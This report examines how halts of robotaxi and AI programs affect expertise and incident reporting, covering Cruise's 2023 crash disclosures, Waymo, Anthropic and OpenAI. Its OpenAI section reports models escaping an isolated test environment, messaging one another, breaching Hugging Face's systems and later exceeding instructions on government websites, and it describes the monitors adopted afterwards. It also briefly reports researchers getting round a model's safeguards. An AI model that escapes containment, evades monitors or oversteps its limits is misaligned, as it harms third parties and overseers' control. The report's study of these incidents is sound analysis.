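| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call; Cruise says it offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst says it didn't | Sent the full video on October 19, with a written account that mentioned the pullover but not the dragging |
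| Journalists | A video that left out everything after the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | Never told them before *Forbes* reported it on October 6 |

The statement to journalists was false. Cruise's communications staff kept giving it out for hours after senior members of the team knew this, partly to avoid another round of news coverage.

The reports to NHTSA went wrong in a more ordinary way. Cruise had assigned them to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, had to approve it. According to notes of a meeting that morning, she had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but the report didn't mention it, even though NHTSA's form asks for "post-crash details". Before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the crash and on the pedestrian's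 condition. One replied that there was no news, meaning about her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the crash as well.

In a just culture, the paralegal's error would probably count as an honest mistake. The lawyers' approval is harder to excuse, because at least one of them knew the missing fact and thought it was important. The DMV got no written report at all, because California then required crash reports only for cars on testing permits.

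### Whether fear kept Cruise quiet

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm's best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same afternoon, so hiding the dragging from the DMV alone would have made little sense. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

Some of the messages Quinn Emanuel collected make the innocent explanation harder to accept. Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the report, quotes an exchange from just after the DMV meeting in which Fenrick wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". Fenrick called this a "bigger concern", so she may have worried that officials had misunderstood, but nobody at Cruise called the DMV to correct them. Other employees recalled colleagues saying that they had "dodged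 a bullet" and were "kind of lucky" not to have been asked.

Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Its finding on intent is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission to the Justice Department in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Critics of punishment could argue that Cruise kept quiet because it expected to be punished. The DMV had cut Cruise's fleet six weeks earlier, and in mid-October Cruise's government affairs team prepared to tell NHTSA that formal investigations were "punitive means to gather information". The argument is reasonable even though the silence came before the suspension, because people respond to penalties they expect.

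But the messages mostly show fear of journalists and the public. Vice presidents wrote that they were "under siege" and "drowning" in bad coverage. Cruise also wanted the DMV's permission to grow, so it would have had a reason to look good even if the DMV never punished anyone. Luu thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that most large companies would probably have been less open. If so, Cruise may simply have brought its industry's habits into a business where a regulator could take away its permit.

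### The suspension

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for taking Cruise's commercial robotaxis off the road. First, the car had tried to pull over with a person underneath it, so the department thought Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian. Second, Cruise had misrepresented safety information on October 3 by not disclosing this movement, which made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety. A companion order suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on similar grounds, but Cruise could still test in California with a person at the wheel.

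Either ground would have justified a suspension under the state's rules, and the order doesn't rank them. The timing suggests that the second mattered a great deal. The DMV received the full video on October 13. Officials told Cruise at a meeting on October 16 that it had misled them, and the DMV suspended its permits on October 24, eleven days after receiving the video. If the DMV had been worried only about the danger, it might have acted sooner, although it may have needed the time to investigate.

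The suspension had no end date and would last until Cruise showed that it had corrected the deficiencies. Cruise first had to answer a list of questions from the DMV. The department asked for the root cause of the crash, the changes Cruise had made to its cars and how it had tested them. It also asked why Cruise had not shared complete data at the start and what it would do differently.

Cruise's silence also delayed any response to the danger. For three weeks, its cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco with software that could let a car drag someone. If the company had told the DMV on October 3 about the dragging, the department could have stopped the cars that day or restricted them until Cruise had a fix.

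A few days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless service everywhere else. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's recall report, after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car could try to pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise had already written an update that it said would have kept the car in place on October 2. NHTSA published the report on November 7, so other developers could read about the most urgent fault five weeks after the crash and two weeks into the suspension.

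The recall addressed only what a car did after a collision. It didn't answer Koopman's question of why the car sped up toward a person in a crosswalk. NHTSA was investigating that broader problem. In two of the four events behind its investigation, Cruise cars came too close to people in crosswalks, and NHTSA learned of both from public reports. The federal order on crash reports didn't cover near misses like these.

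### Layoffs and missing witnesses

Vogt resigned in November. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise dismissed nine executives and, in mid-December, laid off 24 percent of its employees, or about 900 people. Most of those laid off worked in commercial operations and corporate jobs, where there was less to do once the cars stopped carrying passengers. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among people involved directly or indirectly in the briefings to regulators.

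The layoffs on December 14 came while Quinn Emanuel was still investigating. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But only after the layoffs did they learn of the two Arizona operators who had described the crash in Cruise's own October interviews. One operator then declined to talk and the other didn't reply. The lawyers also did not interview four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after losing their jobs. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) called the missing interviews one of the two most notable limitations of the firm's report.

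This is better evidence than anything in the Uber case that a shutdown can make witnesses unavailable to investigators. People who had seen the crash lost their jobs because the service had stopped, and then they wouldn't be interviewed. The loss was still modest, because Cruise's interviewer had written down what the Arizona operators saw, and Quinn Emanuel didn't consider the missing interviews essential. Cruise also chose when to lay people off. The DMV's order didn't require it to do so before its lawyers had spoken to them.

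The technical investigation was less affected. Exponent dated its report December 12, two days before the layoffs. Its staff had inspected the car, gone through the recorded data frame by frame in Cruise's software, and talked often with the company's engineers.

Some gaps in the evidence were unrelated to the halt. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not establish which video he had shown the DMV. Cruise's incident database recorded who had logged in on October 3 but not who had opened the photographs of the scene. Koopman observes that neither report mentions a methodical effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration and communication logs, beyond a download of data from the car.

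Cruise was unusually open when it published both reports on January 25, 2024. It also waived legal privilege over its in-house lawyers' messages from October 2 to November 3, 2023, about the crash and the response to regulators. But to protect confidential business information, it redacted most of the technical report's passages on how the car sensed and tracked the pedestrian in the last second, which a rival's engineers would probably have learned most from. No unredacted version appears to be public, even though the robotaxi business that the redactions protected no longer exists.

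### The settlements and the return to testing

The reports revealed that the Justice Department was also investigating, as Liedtke (2024) reported. Cruise settled with three agencies over the following year:

- In June 2024 the CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500. Cruise had offered $75,000 in January.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and to report more about its operations.
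- In November 2024 it agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The Justice Department deferred the prosecution on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

All three penalties were for what Cruise had told the government or failed to tell it, not for the crash itself. This is roughly consistent with just culture principles. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a business that cost General Motors more than a billion dollars a year, and they did not cause Cruise to close.

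Cruise had meanwhile slowly returned to the road, though it never resumed driverless rides. In the spring of 2024 it sent cars out in Phoenix. First people drove them to gather map data, and then the cars drove themselves with a person at the wheel. Cruise added Dallas and Houston, and in September it went back to the San Francisco Bay Area with a handful of cars.

The DMV's suspension applied only in California, and even there it allowed supervised testing. Cruise itself decided to stop in Arizona and Texas and to restart with human drivers in the cars, so the DMV's order explains only part of the 14 months without driverless service. Cruise's decision was prudent after what had happened, and the company probably needed the time to rebuild its management.

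### What General Motors kept

On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. In February 2025 Cruise cut about half of its remaining staff, and General Motors absorbed most of the others into its driver-assistance work, as it had planned. The chief executive and the chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, left. Cruise had hired Kenner a year earlier to help fix the problems the crash had exposed.

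The split probably preserved some kinds of expertise better than others. An engineer who works on detecting pedestrians can do similar work for a consumer car, but the people who knew how to run a robotaxi service had fewer places to go within General Motors. They had learned how to help a stuck car from another state, deal with firefighters at a crash, and pass information from contractors on the street to executives. Cruise had handled that communication badly in October 2023, and its staff had presumably learned from it. That lesson is of little use to a company that sells cars to drivers, but it would be useful to Waymo and other robotaxi operators.

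By August 2025, General Motors was recruiting former Cruise employees as it renewed its work on self-driving. That autumn it announced a system for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road, and said it was drawing on Cruise's simulation tools and on AI models trained on five million driverless miles. The closure therefore interrupted Cruise's technical work but did not destroy it. General Motors probably let go of more expertise than it meant to, since it was rehiring engineers six months after laying off their colleagues.

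Much less is known about the driving data. A model trained on five million miles retains some of the information in that data, but replaying a particular crash would require the original sensor logs and the software version running at the time. No public record shows whether General Motors kept the logs, the software, or Cruise's internal records of near misses, or how many engineers from the teams responsible for tracking pedestrians and responding to collisions moved to General Motors. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone could replay the October 2 crash today.

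### Why General Motors closed the business

Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash, while its cars were still carrying paying passengers. When General Motors ended the robotaxi program, it cited growing competition as well as the cost of expanding. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable crash or suspension, so heavy losses can be enough to end a self-driving program.

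General Motors also kept funding Cruise after the suspension, putting in another $850 million in June 2024, eight months after the DMV's order. When it gave up that December, the settlements were done and supervised testing was under way in several cities. If trouble with regulators had been the main reason, the company would probably have quit in the winter of 2023, when that trouble was at its worst.

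Still, the halt made the commercial case much weaker. By late 2024 Waymo was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week, and Cruise was giving none. Competition was only partly a separate cause, because Cruise's service had been halted for the previous year while its main rival grew. An owner may accept large losses from a service that is expanding, but they are harder to justify for one that has to restart from supervised testing.

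The suspension probably brought forward a closure that Cruise's losses had already made likely, though it is unclear by how much. Its effect also depended on Cruise's own conduct. If Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging on October 3, the department might still have suspended its permits because it considered the cars dangerous. But Cruise had a software fix for the dragging within about a month, and it would not have had to convince the DMV to trust its account of the fix.

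## Whether the loss comes from the halt or from closure

Uber kept its cars off the road for nine months, Cruise went 14 months without driverless service, and both programs later ended. If expertise fades whenever a program is idle, regulators could protect it by keeping halts short. If most of the loss comes when an owner breaks up the team, a long halt matters mainly because it makes the owner more likely to break it up. Economists have tried to measure how fast organizations lose expertise while idle, mostly by studying factories. Three short or partial halts in 2026 give some idea of what companies do when they expect to resume.

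### How economists measure forgetting

The standard model treats a company's experience as a stock that shrinks a little every month and grows with whatever the company produces:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is accumulated experience in month t, λ (lambda) is the share that survives from one month to the next, and q(t−1) is the previous month's output. If λ is 1, the company forgets nothing, and its experience equals its total past output. If λ is below 1, recent output counts for more than old output, and a company that stops producing loses the same percentage of its experience each month.

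Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied this model to the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984, using Lockheed's data on the labor hours that went into each aircraft. The 112th took about a sixth as many hours as the first. After that the hours rose, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year as the airlines' fortunes changed, and the hours reached a second peak in 1980, when output was high again. Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed laid people off when orders fell, couldn't rehire the same people, and had to train new ones. He also considered a 1977 strike but found that it didn't account for the rise.

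Benkard estimated λ at 0.96 a month, so 61 percent of the experience a company has at the start of a year remains at the end. He also found that doubling a company's experience cut the labor needed to build each aircraft by a little over a third. The table applies his estimates to a company that produces nothing for 19 days, which is how long the government's order kept two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and to one that produces nothing for as long as the Uber and Cruise halts lasted.

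| Time with no output | Experience left | Extra labor needed on the next aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 97% | 2% |
| 9 months | 69% | 26% |
| 14 months | 56% | 43% |

In this model, the loss depends on how much production is cut as well as how long the cut lasts. Suppose a company has produced at a steady rate for years, so that each month's new experience replaces what it forgets. If it then halves its output for nine months, it keeps 85 percent of its experience, compared with 69 percent if it stops completely.

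Layoffs can do the same damage much faster. At Benkard's rate, an idle company loses half its experience in about 17 months. If every employee held an equal share of that experience, dismissing half of them would have the same effect in a day. General Motors cut about half of Cruise's remaining staff in February 2025, although some employees surely knew more than others about why the cars behaved as they did.

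All these figures depend on λ, which economists disagree about. Benkard took his model from Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple's 1990 study of American shipyards in the Second World War, which had found even faster forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the shipyards' records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships they built. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and possibly none. If λ is 1, a company loses none of its experience during a 14-month halt. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate how the model works and are not a forecast for a robotaxi company.

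### Why aircraft assembly is a loose guide to software

Aircraft workers learn largely by repeating tasks, and Lockheed built so few aircraft that some tasks came up rarely. Its unusual union contract also let senior workers claim better jobs when they opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard doubted that forgetting mattered in every industry. At the time, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, shipbuilding and service franchises, which all relied heavily on labor and individual skill and had high turnover.

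Software differs because a fix stays in the code after its author leaves, so a robotaxi brakes as well as it did before. But the company loses the author's reasons for the fix, and may not notice until someone has to change the code and can't tell which parts are safe to touch. Measuring output, as Benkard did, could miss this loss entirely.

The model also assumes that a company learns only by producing. While Uber's cars were parked, its engineers rewrote the software that had failed in Tempe, so they learned a good deal during months that the formula would count as idle. A robotaxi company can still run simulations and study its old logs during a halt, whereas a riveter has little to practice on when there are no aircraft to build.

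Other differences make software companies more vulnerable. Only a few engineers may understand one part of a driving system, so one resignation can take away more knowledge than the loss of one assembly worker. AI developers also replace their models often, so what an engineer knows about an old model becomes less useful even if she stays.

Benkard's work also bears on what happens when staff move to a new employer or project. Lockheed built a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same plants as the others. Only about 70 percent of the experience from one version carried over to the other, and the first of the new aircraft needed about 25 percent more labor than another of the old type would have. Benkard thought even less would carry over between entirely different aircraft. An engineer who moves from robotaxis to driver-assistance features, as some of Cruise's did, probably takes much of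 her expertise with her, but not all of it.

### Long gaps and the memory of failure

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) studied a much longer interruption in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that weapons designers depend on judgment that they acquire by designing and testing weapons and that documents can't fully convey. If all design work stopped for long enough, the experienced designers would retire without training successors. Anyone restarting the work would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

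By their argument, a halt could destroy expertise even if nobody deleted a file, but they were considering a gap of about a generation. After nine months, or even 14, nearly everyone who built a robotaxi is still working somewhere. A company that wants its team back has to persuade people to leave their new jobs.

One part of the argument does apply to shorter halts. Designers developed their judgment partly by seeing how real tests differed from their predictions, so engineers who work only in simulation for a year may get worse at recognizing when the simulation is wrong. Regulators therefore have a reason to allow supervised road tests during a suspension, as the California DMV did with Cruise.

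Research on rockets is more encouraging. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) found that organizations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. In the forgetting model, λ is higher for failures. Since a halt usually follows a failure, a team may be least likely to forget the lesson it most needs to keep.

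But Madsen and Desai measured learning by whether later launches succeeded. An organization that gave up after a failure had no later launches, so their findings don't show what became of its knowledge. The findings do suggest that a company that stops after a serious failure and works out the cause, as is routine in the launch business, can do better afterward, but only if it launches again.

### Argo AI, a closure without a crash

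Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving venture in Pittsburgh, in October 2022, although no crash or regulator had forced them to. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. It had concluded that profitable driverless cars at large scale were a long way off, and wanted to put its money into driver assistance.

Ford and Volkswagen hired some of Argo's roughly 2,000 employees. In March 2023 Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop driver assistance, starting with about 550 people, mostly from Argo. Argo's founders started Stack AV to develop self-driving trucks. Volkswagen kept working on a robotaxi van but turned to the supplier Mobileye for the driving system, so it seems to have had limited use for Argo's software as a complete product.

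Many of Uber's and Cruise's engineers also moved into trucking and driver assistance. If Argo's people scattered the same way without a halt, it is hard to blame regulators for all of the loss at Uber and Cruise. The comparison is rough, because Argo closed when investors were losing patience with self-driving cars generally, and nobody knows what its staff would have done if funding had been easier to find.

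Argo's closure probably taught outsiders less than Uber's crash did, because the NTSB had no fatal Argo crash to investigate and so published no detailed account of weaknesses in Argo's software. Records of any near misses stayed with Argo's owners. A program that closes quietly can lose as many staff as one that closes after a scandal, while leaving the public less to learn from.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

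Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zone, so by the usual definition these were near misses. The California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11, but the public learned of this only six days later.

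MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver. California issues a separate permit for tests with a person at the wheel. If the DMV did not restrict that permit, Waymo can still test a fix on freeways before asking the DMV to lift the restriction.

Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV's order covered only the first two, but Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five. That was sensible, since a car that doesn't recognize a construction closure in California is unlikely to recognize one in Arizona. City service continued, so Waymo had no obvious reason to dismiss the engineers who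 could fix the fault.

The DMV described where the cars had gone wrong, but Paoletto's account of its announcement gives no technical reason for the errors. Outsiders therefore know what kind of failure to look for in other cars, but not which part of the software to check. Waymo had not regained access to the freeways by the end of November.

Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, points out that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had stopped freeway rides in California over safety problems. Waymo still had its engineers, logs and software when its earlier fixes failed, so a repeated failure doesn't prove that anyone lost knowledge. Waymo may have misunderstood the cause, or understood it and still written an inadequate fix. Supporters of halts could also argue that the company returned to freeways too soon.

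### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an order that took both offline.

The order came after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards by wording their requests in a certain way. The model identified vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government was reacting to a danger the researchers had demonstrated, not to an attack. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that the company's chief executive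 had resisted.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license. Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Anthropic's other models stayed available, as its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers on the day of the order.

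The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which is odd for a safety measure because some of the people best able to repair the safeguards may have needed a license to work on them. A 19-day halt leaves little time to forget anything, but it can still hinder learning if it keeps engineers from the system they are supposed to fix.

Anthropic nevertheless had a fix before the end of June. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says that in more than 99 percent of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon found, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations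 (more than 100, according to Bove). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic published a fairly full account of the problem. It reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the halt removed little danger, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can test its claims.

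The episode also led Anthropic to share more with others. The company began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating methods of getting around a model's safeguards. The ratings depend on how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily someone else could find it. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about serious new methods and to let it test the fixes.

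Amazon's researchers found a flaw in the model, and the government shut it down for everyone within days of its release. The next researcher who finds a flaw might reasonably hesitate to write it up, though any such effect doesn't appear in this record.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI connected the breach to its models on July 20, then disclosed it the next day and promised a technical report (OpenAI, 2026).

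OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' activity knocked out an internal service on July 4. The security team opened an investigation, closed some of the security holes and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed within days. But nobody leading the response understood that the models had been communicating with one another and reaching the internet, although another team at OpenAI had seen signs of both in late May. The worst of the breach came after the tests restarted, so a longer stop in early July might well have prevented it.

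That first repair also cleared the messages the models had left for one another. OpenAI could still reconstruct much of what happened because it had other records of the models' reasoning and actions. If it had kept fewer records, an ordinary repair could have destroyed important evidence before anyone knew there was an incident to investigate.

After the breach OpenAI stopped different parts of its work at different times. No authority ordered it to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later reports describe four main steps:

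- Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the tasks individually before letting them resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on the models it planned to release.
- It put its largest planned training run on hold, where it remained in late August.
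- In late September it paused training of its latest models again, and resumed on October 1.

OpenAI kept its products running throughout the halt and continued smaller training runs to check its safeguards. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. So the halt seems to have put more people to work on the failure, whereas Cruise's halt led it to dismiss some of the people who had seen the crash. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research tasks involving Astra, an upcoming model with strong hacking abilities, were still on hold in August. OpenAI prioritized safety research when moving work to its more secure systems, which is a good way to order a restart.

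The company published its full technical report on August 26, about five weeks after the disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, published their own investigation the same day. By comparison, the NTSB took 20 months to report on Uber's crash, but it was independent of Uber and had more to establish from the physical evidence.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Automated monitors now look for dangerous behavior. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covers. OpenAI had used such monitors before the breach, but not on the tests that went wrong. It later ran its current system on the records and found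 that this would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

These measures didn't prevent another lapse. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives this as the reason for the second training pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) says the pause came a few hours after a different disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Both may have contributed to the decision.

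During the brief September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defenses, and it fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, whose developers have since released corrected versions. The Brotli fix is unusually clear evidence that this halt produced knowledge people outside the company could use. Other repairs are harder to assess. METR and Redwood had found several more weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

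OpenAI was slower to tell some of the people affected. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports the Australian government's complaint that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. OpenAI has been reviewing its logs back to January 2026 and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI had kept its staff and files, so losing them can't explain the delay in Australia's case.

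### What length and scope explain

The three halts of 2026 were narrower than Cruise's, and the companies could go on earning money and studying the failure.

| Halt | Who ordered it | What kept running | What became public | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, from November 11 | California DMV; Waymo extended it to other states | City service | The dangerous behavior, without a technical cause | Unfinished at the end of November |
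| Anthropic, June 12 to July 1 | Commerce Department | All its other models | The weakness, the fix and comparisons with other models | New classifier, which the government tested |
| OpenAI, in stages from July | OpenAI | Its products and some research | A technical report and an outside investigation | Wider monitoring and isolation; another lapse in September |

None of the three halts appears to have dispersed the staff who understood the system. This may be because short, partial halts do little damage to expertise, but the companies' wealth would explain it about as well. Waymo belongs to one of the richest companies in the world, and Anthropic and OpenAI had large revenues from products that had not been halted. All three could afford to keep their engineers for much longer than the halts lasted.

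The older cases make it a little easier to separate the effect of a halt's length from the effect of the owner's decisions. Cruise laid off much of its staff only seven weeks after the DMV suspended its permits, while Uber kept paying its engineers through a nine-month halt. Argo's staff dispersed without any halt. A company can evidently lose people early in a halt, or keep most of its engineers through a long one, depending on what its owner is willing to pay for.

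Regulators still matter, because the length and scope of a halt affect how much the owner has to pay to keep the staff. Length and scope matter most for companies with little cash and a single product, and none of the 2026 halts tested such a company.

A company that keeps its engineers may still fail again. Waymo and OpenAI both stopped, kept their engineers and attempted repairs, but Waymo's cars returned to a construction zone and an OpenAI model reached the internet again. Keeping the team together gives a company the chance to learn from an incident, but it still has to find the right cause and check that the fix works before putting the system back into use.

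## Whether fear of punishment reduces reporting

Halting one company's program can change behavior at other companies. An engineer who sees a rival's staff lose their jobs after a crash may decide not to report her own near miss. Her employer's executives may instead decide to disclose more if they believe, as Koopman does, that Cruise had to stop mainly because it withheld information about the dragging. Economists have a simple model of the choice between reporting and hiding, and researchers have studied how air traffic controllers, hospitals and factories make that choice.

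### When hiding costs less than reporting

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, analyzed the choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In a simplified version of their model, a company that has had an incident reports it if

R < p × F

Here R is what the company loses by reporting the incident, F is what it loses if it hides the incident and someone finds out, and p is the chance that someone does. Both R and F include fines, lawsuits, bad publicity and income lost during a halt.

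A hypothetical example shows how the two main remedies work. Suppose reporting would cost a company $500 million and getting caught would cost it $1 billion.

| Situation | Chance of discovery (p) | Cost of reporting (R) | Expected cost of hiding (p × F) | Company's choice | Expected cost of the incident to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.2 | $500 million | $200 million | Hides it | $200 million |
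| Better detection | 0.6 | $500 million | $600 million | Reports it | $500 million |
| Milder treatment of those who report | 0.2 | $150 million | $200 million | Reports it | $150 million |

Better detection and milder treatment both lead companies to report incidents, but they have opposite effects on prevention. Better detection makes an incident worse for the company, which gives it more reason to avoid one, whereas milder treatment weakens that reason.

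Kaplow and Shavell showed that a regulator can avoid most of this drawback by making reporting only slightly cheaper than hiding. If reporting cost $199 million, the company would still report, and it would have almost as much reason to prevent incidents as before. The regulator would also spend less on finding incidents. In practice a regulator can't set the discount so precisely. It doesn't know p, because nobody can count the incidents that companies have successfully hidden.

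Penalty discounts for companies that report their own misconduct can do harm if they are too generous. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) analyzes cases in which misconduct pays and deterrence is weak, and concludes that such discounts can make the misconduct more profitable. A robotaxi company that expected lenient treatment after a crash might take the safety drivers out of its cars sooner.

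A regulator could instead raise F, but in the example the company would report at the original odds only if F exceeded $2.5 billion, and all but a few programs are worth less than that to their owners.

Regulators also control only part of R, the cost of reporting. If $400 million of the $500 million came from lawsuits and lost customers, reporting would still cost twice as much as hiding even if the regulator waived every penalty. Cruise's internal messages in October 2023 showed mostly fear of how journalists and the public would react, which a promise of leniency from the DMV would not have relieved.

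The chance of discovery varies widely between AI systems. A robotaxi crashes on a public street, often in front of witnesses, while an AI model that misbehaves in a developer's internal tests may leave evidence only in the developer's logs. If the chance of discovery, p, is 0.01, hiding the incident costs the company in the example only $10 million on average, so a regulator would have to make reporting cost less than that or get access to the logs.

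The model also treats the company as a single person. A discount for the company doesn't help an engineer whose manager can fire her for reporting.

### Protecting pilots who report

Aviation has the best-known scheme for making it safer for people to report incidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

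The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA's analysts read each one and sometimes call the reporter for details. They remove anything that identifies the reporter and return the part of the form with the name on it, date-stamped, as a receipt. The rest can go into a public database.

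If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or a suspension, though the FAA can still put the violation on record. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations by pilots with a clean five-year record. It doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or violations that show the pilot lacked the qualifications or competence to fly. Pilots must be able to prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date they learned or should have learned of it.

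In the model, R is close to zero because NASA doesn't pass the pilot's name to the FAA. The report also reduces what the pilot loses if the FAA finds out anyway. A pilot who meets the conditions is therefore better off reporting, no matter how likely the FAA is to find out. A company under threat of a halt can't easily get the same protection, because a regulator can't stop a dangerous fleet without knowing whose it is.

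NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, which shows that aviation workers will describe their own mistakes on these terms. It is unclear how many they would have described without the waiver. The program began across the whole country at once, so there are no similar pilots without it to compare them with. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for measuring how well the reporting system worked. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

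### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Danish air traffic controllers seldom reported their mistakes because they could be prosecuted or named in the press. In 2000 the head of their association explained this on national television, and the next year parliament changed the law. The new law required controllers and pilots to report certain events, but protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. It also made the reports confidential and exempted them from freedom of information requests. The protection from punishment did not cover accidents, sabotage, or drug or alcohol abuse.

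Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year of the new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before (Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, 2003). Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

The increase in reported losses of separation is more informative than the increase in total reports. The total rose about 65-fold largely because controllers began reporting minor events that they would never have written up before. But they were already supposed to report losses of separation, and those reports roughly tripled. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of these events.

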